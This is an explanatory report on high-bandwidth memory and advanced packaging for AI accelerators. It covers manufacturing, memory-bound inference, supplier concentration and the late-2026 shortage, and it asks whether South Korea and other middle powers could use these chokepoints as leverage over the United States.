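# Memory chips, advanced packaging and middle-power leverage over frontier AI

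## What are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and why does frontier AI need them?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is memory for processors that need data very fast. It consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and sits right beside the processor. Advanced packaging is the manufacturing step that joins the memory and processor so densely that they work as one unit. Both go into AI accelerators, the processors built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, runs on many thousands of these accelerators. Three firms make nearly all HBM, two of them South Korean, and one Taiwanese firm does most of the packaging.

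### How an accelerator is made

Nvidia's B300 accelerator (also called Blackwell Ultra), for example, does its arithmetic on logic dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A lithography machine can print only a limited area in one exposure, called the reticle limit, and the B300 needs more silicon than that, so Nvidia joins two dies of that size, with 208 billion transistors between them. Eight stacks of HBM surround the logic dies. Each stack holds twelve DRAM dies, for a total of 96 per accelerator.

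Those memory dies start out much like any other DRAM. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that they differ in the wiring that runs through them. The memory maker etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry signals and power between layers. It then fixes the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds the back away until the copper ends appear, and adds tiny solder bumps on both sides. TSVs take up room that could have stored data. SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker, fits 0.296 gigabits into each square millimetre of one of its ordinary DDR4 dies but only 0.16 into its HBM3.

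Memory makers then stack the DRAM chips. SK hynix melts all the solder joints of a stack in one pass and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound, while Samsung and the American firm Micron press and heat each layer in turn. A base die at the bottom of the stack passes data between the DRAM above and the processor alongside. Up to HBM3E, memory makers used a DRAM process for the base die. HBM4 uses a logic process, the kind used to make processors, and *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) notes that this leaves room for extra circuits, such as the memory controller that used to sit on the processor. SK hynix tests each finished stack before shipping it, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a set of notes from a chip-industry conference. An undetected dead stack would waste expensive packaging space.

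The last big step is to connect the stacks to the logic dies. A single HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires to its neighbour, and an ordinary circuit board cannot hold lines that fine and that close together. Packaging firms therefore set the dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very dense wiring, and mount the interposer on a substrate that connects to the board. TSMC's version is CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. It comes in three forms, which TSMC's *CoWoS* describes:

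- CoWoS-S, in production since 2012, has a single silicon interposer of up to about 2,700 square millimetres, or 3.3 reticles.
- CoWoS-R, in volume production since 2023, replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper.
- CoWoS-L, in volume production since 2024, embeds small silicon bridges in a larger moulded layer, only where dies need the densest links, so the whole package can grow.

TechInsights (2025), a firm that takes chips apart to identify who made each part, found that Nvidia's Blackwell generation uses CoWoS-L packaging, with eight SK hynix memory stacks next to the two logic dies.

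HBM has gone through six generations since 2013. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, list the maximum figures for each. (A gibibyte, GiB, is about 7% more than a gigabyte.)

| Generation | Introduced | Data lines per stack | Bandwidth per stack | Most dies per stack | Most capacity per stack | Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
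| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 128 GB/s | 4 | 4 GiB | – |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 307 GB/s | 8 | 8 GiB | V100 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 461 GB/s | 12 | 24 GiB | A100 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 819 GB/s | 12 | 24 GiB | H100 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 1,254 GB/s | 16 | 48 GiB | B100 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 2,048 GB/s | 16 | 64 GiB | R100 |

HBM4 gets its higher bandwidth by doubling the number of data lines, although the standard lowers the top speed of each one. Nvidia has gone beyond the standard, giving its Rubin GPU, the successor to Blackwell, up to 22 terabytes per second (TB/s) from eight stacks, or 2.75 TB/s per stack. That may have been too ambitious, since *Für Vera Rubin* (Schilling, 2026) reported that Nvidia had lowered its HBM4 speed requirement in October. Still, Nvidia said in December 2026 that it was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. Each rack has 72 GPUs and 576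 HBM4 stacks, so *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (Park Ji-eun [박지은], 2026) puts the total at about 576,000 stacks a month.

### Why stacking is hard

HBM has to sit right against the edge of the processor, because longer wires add delay and use more energy. Patel, Xie and Bennett note that only two of the processor's four edges are free for HBM, since the other two carry links to the rest of the system. This limits how many stacks can fit, so adding more memory means making the stacks taller.

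Each added layer is one more bond that can fail, and a failed bond usually ruins the whole stack, good dies included. If every layer succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the share of good stacks with *n* layers is *p* to the power *n*. Take a success rate of 95% per layer, a figure chosen for illustration:

- eight layers: 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% good stacks
- twelve layers: 0.95¹² ≈ 54% good stacks

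At a 54% yield, the maker uses about 22 dies for every good twelve-layer stack. Per gigabyte delivered, the twelve-layer stack uses 23% more silicon than the eight-layer one. This difference shrinks quickly as the process improves. At a 99% yield per layer, the same formula gives a yield of 92% for eight layers and 89% for twelve. But the formula overstates the yield of tall stacks, because small faults add up. A slight tilt that does no harm over a few layers can put a higher layer out of line.

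This trade-off affects what Nvidia buys. In August 2026 the company reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix to supply more of their HBM4 in eight-layer stacks. *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) attributes the request to heat, packaging yields and scarce supply.

Height also limits the number of layers, because a stack has to be level with the logic die beside it. The industry standard allowed 720 micrometres through HBM3E and now allows 775, the thickness of a standard silicon wafer, so going higher would mean changing the equipment for logic chips as well. Fitting more layers within that height requires thinner dies and narrower gaps between them. For its twelve-layer product, SK hynix made the DRAM dies 40% thinner than before and the gaps 13% narrower, and had to find a way to stop the thinned wafers from bending.

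Heat is another problem. Power has to travel up through the TSVs to the top of the stack, heat has to escape, and DRAM tolerates heat badly. Patel, Xie and Bennett cite data from the big cloud companies in which HBM faults are the leading cause of GPU failures. SK hynix had twelve-layer HBM4 in production in 2026 and was still qualifying sixteen-layer stacks. The company expects heat to become the main obstacle as stacks approach twenty layers.

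### Why processors wait for memory

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a finished model is called inference, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) divides it into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once. The processor uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt, so the speed of prefill depends on how fast the processor can do arithmetic. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The processor uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition, then has to fetch it again for the next token.

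When an Nvidia B300 runs decode for one user, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. According to Nvidia's specifications, the chip can perform about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 8 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 625 operations for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. Decode for one user, with one byte per weight, involves only two operations per byte.

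The imbalance has grown. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. Moving data also takes far more energy than calculating with it. Patel and Singh put the energy for one read from off-chip DRAM at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

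The minimum time per token for a single sequence is roughly (*W* + *K*) / *B*, where *W* is the size of the weights the processor has to read, *K* is the size of the key-value cache (the stored intermediate results for everything in the conversation so far), and *B* is the memory bandwidth. If we ignore the cache and assume each token requires reading 100 GB of weights, memory at 8 TB/s takes 12.5 milliseconds per token, so the model can write at most 80 tokens a second. Memory at 1.8 TB/s takes about 56 milliseconds, which lowers the limit to 18 tokens a second. Doubling the processor's arithmetic speed would not raise either limit.

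These are ceilings, and real systems can fall well short of them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion weights serving one user at a time. Nvidia's modest L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%. Doubling a chip's rated bandwidth therefore does not always double its speed, though the 27% may not carry over to frontier models, which are far larger.

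### Batching and capacity

Companies that serve many users partly avoid this problem by batching, in which the processor reads the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for everyone in the batch. It must still read a separate cache for each user. *BOOST* (2026), a paper on faster inference, gives the cache of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as 1 GB per user at a context of 32,000 tokens. If the model in the 100 GB example had the same cache size and served 100 users from memory at 8 TB/s, each step would read 200 GB and take 25 milliseconds. Each user would get 40 tokens a second instead of 80, but the accelerator would produce 4,000 in total.

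That only works if everything fits in memory, so capacity matters as well as speed. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of HBM and the B300 has 288 GB. After storing 100 GB of weights, the H200 has room for 41 such users and the B300 for 188. If both chips are full and read their whole memory at every step, at 4.8 and 8 TB/s respectively, the H200 could produce about 1,400 tokens a second. The B300 could produce about 5,200, nearly four times as many, with two thirds more bandwidth and about twice the capacity.

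Large models do not fit in one accelerator's memory. DeepSeek R1 has 670 GB of weights, which take at least five H200s or three B300s to hold, not counting the memory needed to serve users. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for any one token. This reduces how much data the system reads per token, but it still has to keep all the sub-networks in memory.

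A shortage of HBM can therefore change the design of accelerators. In August 2026 Nvidia was testing versions of its upcoming Rubin Ultra with much less memory, according to *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026). Li expected that cloud companies might have to rethink how many GPUs a large model needs.

Training, the process that sets the model's weights, looks more like prefill. It pushes huge amounts of text through the model in parallel and performs many operations for each byte it reads, so arithmetic is more often the limit. HBM also matters for training, which has to keep the weights and a great deal of working data close to the processor. All the leading accelerators use HBM for both training and inference. In addition, much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing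 those attempts is inference, with the same slow decode. A laboratory short of HBM would therefore have trouble both serving its current model and developing the next one.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that HBM rose from about half of what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on components for their AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two thirds by the end of 2025.

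### Chokepoints and middle powers

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with few suppliers, few substitutes and high barriers to entry. HBM and advanced packaging both look like candidates because buyers cannot leave them out and the difficulty of stacking deters newcomers. Chokepoints in hardware interest people who work on compute governance, the idea of steering AI development by tracking, allocating or limiting the chips it needs. Because accelerators are physical objects that must be made and shipped, they can be counted and controlled more readily than software or ideas, which cross borders easily.

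Middle powers are states with substantial economic or technological strength that cannot match the United States or China across all of AI. There is no fixed list of them. Chatham House, the London think tank, argues that the older measures of economic, military and diplomatic strength still matter, but that a distinctive capability such as semiconductor manufacturing can raise a country's standing in AI.

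On that reading, South Korea belongs because of SK hynix and Samsung. The Netherlands has ASML, which builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns. Japan supplies materials and tools throughout the industry. For instance, Namics helped develop the compound that SK hynix moulds around its stacks. None of the three countries comes near the United States or China in frontier models or total computing power.

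An account of who holds what in this supply chain would make little sense without Taiwan, which has its own government and export rules and is where TSMC does most of its advanced packaging. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China, and few governments have formal diplomatic relations with it, so calling it a middle-power state takes a side in that dispute. Here, "middle power" describes Taiwan's economic position, not its legal status.

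The United States and China build the most capable AI models, and the American ones run largely on memory from South Korea and packaging from Taiwan. A state that controls a scarce part has leverage only if another state would change a decision for fear of losing access to it. The question is whether American dependence gives middle powers bargaining power over who gets advanced AI, on what terms and under what limits.

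## Who makes them, and how concentrated is the supply?

SK hynix took half of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung a third and Micron the rest. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) shows how quickly the gap between the two Korean firms has narrowed:

| Quarter | SK hynix, share of HBM revenue | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
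| Third, 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| First, 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Second, 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Samsung may since have taken the lead. The investment bank Bernstein estimated Samsung's HBM revenue for the third quarter at $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein based this on Korean export statistics, which list HBM by province. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong, while SK hynix produces in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. The ranking is fragile because exports from SK hynix's two provinces nearly doubled between August and September, so a few weeks' delay in shipping could change which company came first.

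Samsung's own account is more modest: it told investors in October that its share of HBM had caught up with its share of all DRAM, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. The market researcher TrendForce put that DRAM share at 37.8% for the third quarter, 박 (2026) reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. If Samsung had the same share of HBM and Micron kept its 18%, SK hynix would still have had about 44%.

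Supply shifted with HBM4, the current generation. In January 2026 TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Supply About Two-Thirds of NVIDIA HBM4* (2026) passed on Korean press reports that SK hynix would get most of the orders for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. By June Samsung was ahead. According to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026), Samsung was the first to complete validation and began shipping in the second quarter. SK hynix had trouble synchronising the interface, delayed mass production to the third quarter and moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM. Micron was still making mostly HBM3E.

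By a rough estimate, Samsung earned at least 58% of the two Korean firms' HBM4 revenue in the third quarter. Samsung told investors that HBM4 brought in 60% of its HBM revenue that quarter, or about $5.2 billion on Bernstein's estimate. SK hynix told investors that it expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E only in the fourth quarter (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), so HBM4 presumably made up less than half of its HBM revenue, or under $3.8 billion.

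Forecasts of market share in bits instead of dollars show the same trend. In March, TrendForce (2026) projected that SK hynix's share would fall from 59% in 2025 to 50% in 2026, while Samsung's would rise from 20% to 28%. UBS expects Samsung to lead in HBM in 2027 with 41%, ahead of SK hynix with 39% and Micron with 20% (권, 2026).

For national leverage, Samsung and SK hynix's combined share of HBM revenue matters more than how they split it. Share moved mostly between the two companies, which together had 79% in every quarter from mid-2025 to early 2026 and slightly more after that.

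### Measuring the concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) turns a list of market shares into one number. To compute it, square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. For HBM at the end of 2025:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scores the layers of the AI supply chain on this index and gives the same figure. US antitrust agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which here is 2.4.

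Antitrust agencies care about firms, but a government can sometimes direct all the firms on its territory at once. Counted by the firms' home countries, the same market has two participants, South Korea with 79% and the United States with 21%:

79² + 21² = 6,241 + 441 = 6,682

Since then, the index by firm has fallen to about 3,900 and the index by country has risen to about 7,200, based on shares for the second quarter of 2026. Both figures are slightly too high because the rounded shares add up to more than 100%. The HBM market is now split more evenly among suppliers, but buyers depend a little more on one country.

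Other steps in the chain compare as follows. The first three columns come from Akimitsu, and the last is 10,000 divided by the index.

| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% for the top three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 57% (SK hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
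| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

The packaging score is 90², or 8,100. This is a lower bound, because Akimitsu leaves out the square of the remaining 10%, as if many tiny firms shared it. If a single rival held all of that 10%, the index would rise only to 8,200. By this measure, packaging is much more of a bottleneck than memory. An accelerator designer turned away by Samsung can ask SK hynix or Micron, but has almost no alternative to TSMC. Cloud services, which get far more attention from competition authorities, fall below the 1,800 threshold.

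Economists have often warned against inferring market power directly from such numbers, and Akimitsu discusses these warnings at length. A market can be concentrated because one firm is better at the job, and the score depends on how the analyst defines the market. Akimitsu answers that each of these layers is a single production step with few or no ready substitutes, so the markets are defined correctly. This is persuasive for EUV machines, which only one company makes, but less certain for packaging. TSMC's 90% is a share of CoWoS, its own version of the technology. If designers could move to another kind of packaging, the relevant market would be larger and TSMC's share of it smaller.

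The index also leaves out the buyers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's share of world HBM consumption rose from roughly 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025. That share alone would give the same index for buyers a value of at least 5,625 (75 squared), which makes the buying side of the HBM market more concentrated than the selling side. Samsung and SK hynix could not easily replace a customer of that size. This would normally put them in a weak position, but it matters less while demand far exceeds supply.

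### Firms, plants and equipment

South Korea's 79% share is based on where the firms are headquartered. A government that wants to stop a shipment may care more about where the factory is or who built the machines in it.

The two Korean firms' factories are largely in Korea, which is why Bernstein could estimate their sales from provincial exports. SK hynix's newest plant, M15X in Cheongju, was due to reach full capacity at the end of 2026. Micron is based in Idaho but makes most of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, chiefly around Taichung and in Hiroshima. Market trackers count its HBM by firm, not by plant, so the split between Taiwan and Japan is uncertain, but it hardly affects the HHI. If Micron made its 21% share in equal parts in the two places, the HHI by plant location would be about 6,460, compared with 6,682 by headquarters.

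The change is in the American share, which drops from 21% to little or nothing. Washington has legal authority over Micron, but a blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan could still stop some of Micron's output, along with most of TSMC's packaging. Micron therefore gives the United States less supply security than its nationality suggests. It also has only about a third of the HBM wafer capacity of its Korean rivals, according to Korean press reports summarised by TrendForce.

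In September 2026, 22% of South Korea's HBM exports by value went to Malaysia, which has a large chip assembly and testing industry, rather than straight to Taiwan. Bernstein thought much of this came from SK hynix.

Akimitsu puts the combined share of the five largest makers of chip-manufacturing equipment at 70%. Three are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), one is Dutch (ASML) and one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron). Memory makers use ASML's EUV machines to print their most advanced DRAM, so the Netherlands has leverage over South Korean production as well as TSMC's. The United States can restrict exports from foreign factories that use American equipment through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software. Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers of packaging materials also have leverage over chipmakers,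 though less than the equipment makers do.

So South Korea clearly leads in HBM, both by where firms are based and by where plants are located, but it cannot make HBM without machines from countries that have their own export controls. The United States has a strong hold on the equipment but produces very little HBM.

### How the bottleneck moved from packaging to memory

Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate of where these parts go. It covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI chips. Epoch AI used sales data, adjusted for inventories and manufacturing delays, to estimate how many chips of each type the four produced in a quarter. It then multiplied those numbers by the parts needed for each chip, allowing for faulty units, and compared the totals with estimates of world supply. It ran the model 10,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs,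 to obtain 90% intervals.

From late 2024 to early 2025, packaging was the tightest constraint, and the four designers together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded, and by the end of 2025 the designers were using 80 to 85% of a larger supply. Meanwhile, HBM ran short. The designers' share of it jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept rising until they were using nearly all of the world's supply in the second half of the year.

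Epoch AI says the jump happened because newer chips carry far more memory than older ones, which raised demand, and because Chinese buyers dropped out. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new US export controls closed that market.

"Nearly all" is an uncertain estimate. Quarterly estimates are less certain than annual ones, and Epoch AI gives about a 5% chance that its figure for the four designers' HBM use in 2025 exceeds the total world supply, which would be impossible. The model counts the rest of the supply as "Other", which combines stockpiles, unused capacity, error, and purchases by companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Huawei. Still, this residual is consistent with outside evidence where it exists. It rose to about 38% of HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese firms were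 reportedly stockpiling.

Advanced logic, the third major component, was easier to get. The four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. They could gain little HBM this way because it has almost no other users.

Spending followed the shortage. The four designers' bill for components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for some $20 billion of the increase. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI broke the bill down by quarter:

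| Component | Share, Q1 2024 | Share, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% (48–56%) | 63% (60–67%) |
| Packaging | 19% (14–24%) | 15% (11–19%) |
| Logic dies | 14% (12–17%) | 13% (10–16%) |
| Other parts | 15% (13–18%) | 10% (8–10%) |

The ranges in brackets show what happens if only that component's cost differs from the central estimate. Epoch AI also gives a wider range, which assumes that every other component's cost errs in the opposite direction. For HBM's share, that range is 42 to 62% at the start and 54 to 73% at the end. The two ranges overlap, but the share could have failed to rise only if Epoch AI greatly underestimated HBM's cost in 2024 and greatly overestimated it in 2025, while making the reverse errors for everything else. A real increase is far more likely, though its exact size is uncertain.

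These shares help show what kind of pressure a supplier could exert. Akimitsu uses a standard economic result that a 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. Gallium, a metal that China refines almost alone, has such a small share that its price hardly matters, and the danger is losing the supply altogether. HBM does not fit this pattern, although Akimitsu extends it to upstream chokepoints in general. HBM makes up 63% of component costs, so a 10% increase in its price raises those costs by 6.3%. The same increase in packaging prices adds only 1.5%.

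Even Nvidia, whose revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, forecast that its gross margin would slip to between 71 and 72% in the fourth quarter. 이 (2026), in *[글로벌 이슈K] "엔비디아도 못 피한 원가 압박"···삼성·SK하이닉스, 가격 협상력 커졌다*, attributes the expected decline to memory prices. With margins that high, Nvidia can pay much more for memory before it would consider buying less.

### The shortage in late 2026

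SK hynix announced in October 2026 that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out until 2029. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]* (권 and 박, 2026) shows that this claim combines signed contracts with orders still under negotiation. The company's long-term contracts with 14 customers, including the big cloud companies, covered just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Its operating margin for the quarter was 80%, which is very high for a manufacturer.

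Samsung reported a day later that it had sold all its HBM for 2027, signed long-term contracts with ten large memory customers and was negotiating with ten more. It aims to have 60 to 70% of its 2030 capacity under such contracts.

Customers are also paying well in advance. SK hynix's contracts include deposits, so that customers cannot easily abandon their purchase plans. According to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*, which collects company filings, Micron's long-term customer contract liabilities (broadly, money customers have paid for goods they will get more than a year later) were $12.9 billion in September 2026, up from $142 million a year earlier. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the EUV machines to go in them.

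The shortage has spread well beyond AI because HBM uses so much silicon. Silicon Almanac cites a TrendForce estimate that by the end of 2026 HBM will take 22% of the three big makers' DRAM wafers but provide only 9% of their DRAM bits. Each bit of HBM therefore uses nearly three times as much wafer as a bit of other DRAM, so moving wafers to HBM makes ordinary memory scarcer. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts that data centres will take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. In June, US trade associations for carmakers, medical device manufacturers, retailers and others asked the Trump administration to act on the shortage. Any government that cut memory supplies now would also hurt those industries, unless it could confine the cut to HBM.

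Supply cannot increase quickly. Turning a wafer into a packaged HBM4 stack takes more than six months, and a new factory costs $15 to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start production. TrendForce forecast that DRAM contract prices, including HBM, would rise another 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter. It expected the pace to slow, partly because long-term contracts now cap the price on about half of all purchases.

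No one knows how long the shortage will last. SK hynix expects it to continue through 2030, while Samsung and UBS speak of 2028. Memory makers have an interest in predicting a long shortage, and the industry's forecasting record is poor. In November 2018 the trade statistics body WSTS predicted that memory revenue would fall by 0.3% in 2019, but it fell by 32.6%. SK hynix itself is hedging by building the shells of new factories early and installing equipment only as demand appears.

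The long-term contracts will stay in force through some changes in the market, and they bind the sellers too. If the South Korean government wanted to withhold HBM in 2027, it would have to make Samsung and SK hynix break agreements with their largest customers, some of whom have already paid.

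## When does control of a scarce input become bargaining power?

South Korea would be badly hurt by breaking its chipmakers' contracts with their largest customers. Threatening to do so makes sense only if the other side would give something up to avoid it. Economists and political scientists have studied when such threats work since the 1940s, mostly in cases where great powers threatened smaller states. A middle power that hopes to use memory chips against the United States has to apply this work to the reverse case, and some of it is evidence against the idea.

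### Dependence, hubs and rules

The economist Albert Hirschman published the founding text on the subject, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, in 1945, after watching Germany use trade to put pressure on its neighbours before the war. Its central idea, as the economic historian Barry Eichengreen summarises it, is the "influence effect", by which a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. Larger states have an advantage because the same billion dollars of trade is a larger share of a smaller partner's economy.

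Adam Smith expected free trade to run "in a great number of small channels", so that no country need fear losing any one of them. Hirschman doubted this and devised a measure of how concentrated a country's trade was. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) note in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that his measure became the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which economists now use almost entirely for firms. Scoring HBM by country is closer to Hirschman's purpose, and the result, about 7,200, shows that supply is highly concentrated. But South Korea is the much smaller economy, so it has bargaining power only if its memory is hard enough to replace to offset the difference in size.

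Political scientists later turned from pairs of countries to networks. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that businesses tend to route their dealings through a few hubs for efficiency. A state with authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, it needs laws and agencies that can make the hub obey. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages for some 11,000 financial institutions, and the United States and its European allies can shut a country out of it if they agree. Much internet traffic passes through the United States, whose government had the legal means to monitor it but not to cut other states off.

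South Korea has authority over two of the three HBM makers, but to use that as leverage it would also need the legal power to stop their sales. Farrell and Newman expect that where several countries share the hubs of a network, they may have to act together. The third HBM maker, Micron, is American, so in a dispute with the United States, South Korea could hardly count on Washington to restrict Micron's sales.

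Reliance on HBM is closer to ordinary dependence on a foreign supplier, which Farrell and Newman treat as a separate and older source of power, than to reliance on a hub in their sense. Each bank that joins SWIFT makes it more useful to the others, so it is hard for one bank to leave on its own. SK hynix's memory doesn't become more useful to one customer when others buy it. The supplier's power therefore lasts only as long as alternatives are scarce, because a customer would switch as soon as another company had suitable stacks to sell.

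*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the practice as exploiting a network position to "gain a bargaining advantage over others in a contained system". A dispute over memory chips might not stay contained, since the United States could respond by imposing tariffs or financial restrictions, or by casting doubt on its military commitments.

Structural power, which the British scholar Susan Strange defined as "the power to decide how things shall be done", is a deeper advantage than relational power, the ability to get another state to do a particular thing. A country can make a part that everyone needs and still sell it under rules that another country wrote. American firms design most of the leading accelerators and much of the software and equipment behind them, which gives the United States a say over what memory makers produce and where they may sell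 it.

### How much a threat can buy

Clayton and colleagues turn these ideas into a mathematical model. In it, a government or firm gives in to a demand only if doing so leaves it no worse off than refusing. They call this condition the participation constraint. It means that no threat can extract a concession that would hurt the target more than the threatened punishment. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to withdraw its support for the pound, and Britain pulled its troops out because a currency crisis looked worse than withdrawal.

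For a threat to stop selling something, they work out the damage in a model of a small economy that buys many inputs at world prices. Let Ω be the share of its spending that goes on the threatened inputs. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can do another's job, and let β, a number below 1, describe returns to scale. After a complete cut-off, output falls to this fraction of its former level:

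(1 − Ω)^(β / (σ − 1))

The formula holds when σ is above 1. At 1 or below, losing any input stops production altogether. With β close to 1, it gives the following results:

| Share of spending cut off (Ω) | Ease of substitution (σ) | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 16% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 5% | 2 | 5% |
| 5% | 1.1 | 40% |

Losing an input that takes up a twentieth of the budget can do nearly as much damage as losing one that takes up half, if nothing can replace it. No other component can replace HBM in current accelerators, so the elasticity of substitution (σ) between HBM and the rest of the chip is very low.

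The formula greatly understates the early damage from a Korean HBM cut-off. Korean and American HBM are close substitutes once a customer has qualified both, which suggests a high σ and little damage. But the formula assumes that the target can buy as much as it likes from other suppliers at the going price, and in late 2026 those suppliers had little to spare.

In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a dominant state, or hegemon, that can punish one refusal in several fields at once, for instance by withholding both semiconductors and access to the dollar system. They prove that such a state gets the most power by linking as many relationships as it can. This result is unfavourable to middle powers. South Korea might have one input it could withhold, while the United States has several, which give it escalation dominance, the ability to make a dispute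 more damaging than the other side can bear.

### Three conditions and a simple test

Dylan Rogers (2026), in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, asks what a middle power would need in order to overcome this. Rogers, who worked on international AI policy at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote the essay as a preview of a longer paper. It draws on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, who recognised the importance of Dutch control over ASML. Rogers judges that this control gave the Netherlands little real leverage over Washington, and concludes that a middle power has to meet three conditions:

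1. It controls an input that the leading powers cannot easily substitute.
2. Losing the input costs the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand escalation for long enough to matter.

Escalation can stay within the same supply chain (vertical), for example through a ban on selling chipmaking equipment to the middle power, or move to another field such as finance or defence (horizontal).

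An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions interact. Suppose that in a cut-off the leading power loses 10 a month and the middle power loses 6 a month in sales. Retaliation adds 8 a month to the middle power's losses, and the middle power can hold out for six months. Over those six months it loses 6 × (6 + 8) = 84 to inflict a loss of 6 × 10 = 60, so the threat is weak. If retaliation adds only 2 a month, the middle power loses 48 to inflict the same 60, and a bargain becomes possible. The two sides lose the same amount when retaliation adds 4 a month, which is the difference between their direct losses.

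The choice of six months does not affect which side loses more. If monthly costs stay the same, the side that has lost less after one month will also have lost less after twenty. Time matters when stockpiles and substitutes change those costs. Every row of the table except the first uses the milder retaliation of 2 a month.

| Case, over six months | Leading power loses | Middle power loses |
|---|---|---|
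| Retaliation of 8 a month | 60 | 84 |
| Retaliation of 2 a month | 60 | 48 |
| The leading power has two months' stock | 40 | 48 |
| Substitutes reduce its loss by 1 each month | 45 | 48 |
| Both stock and substitutes | 26 | 48 |

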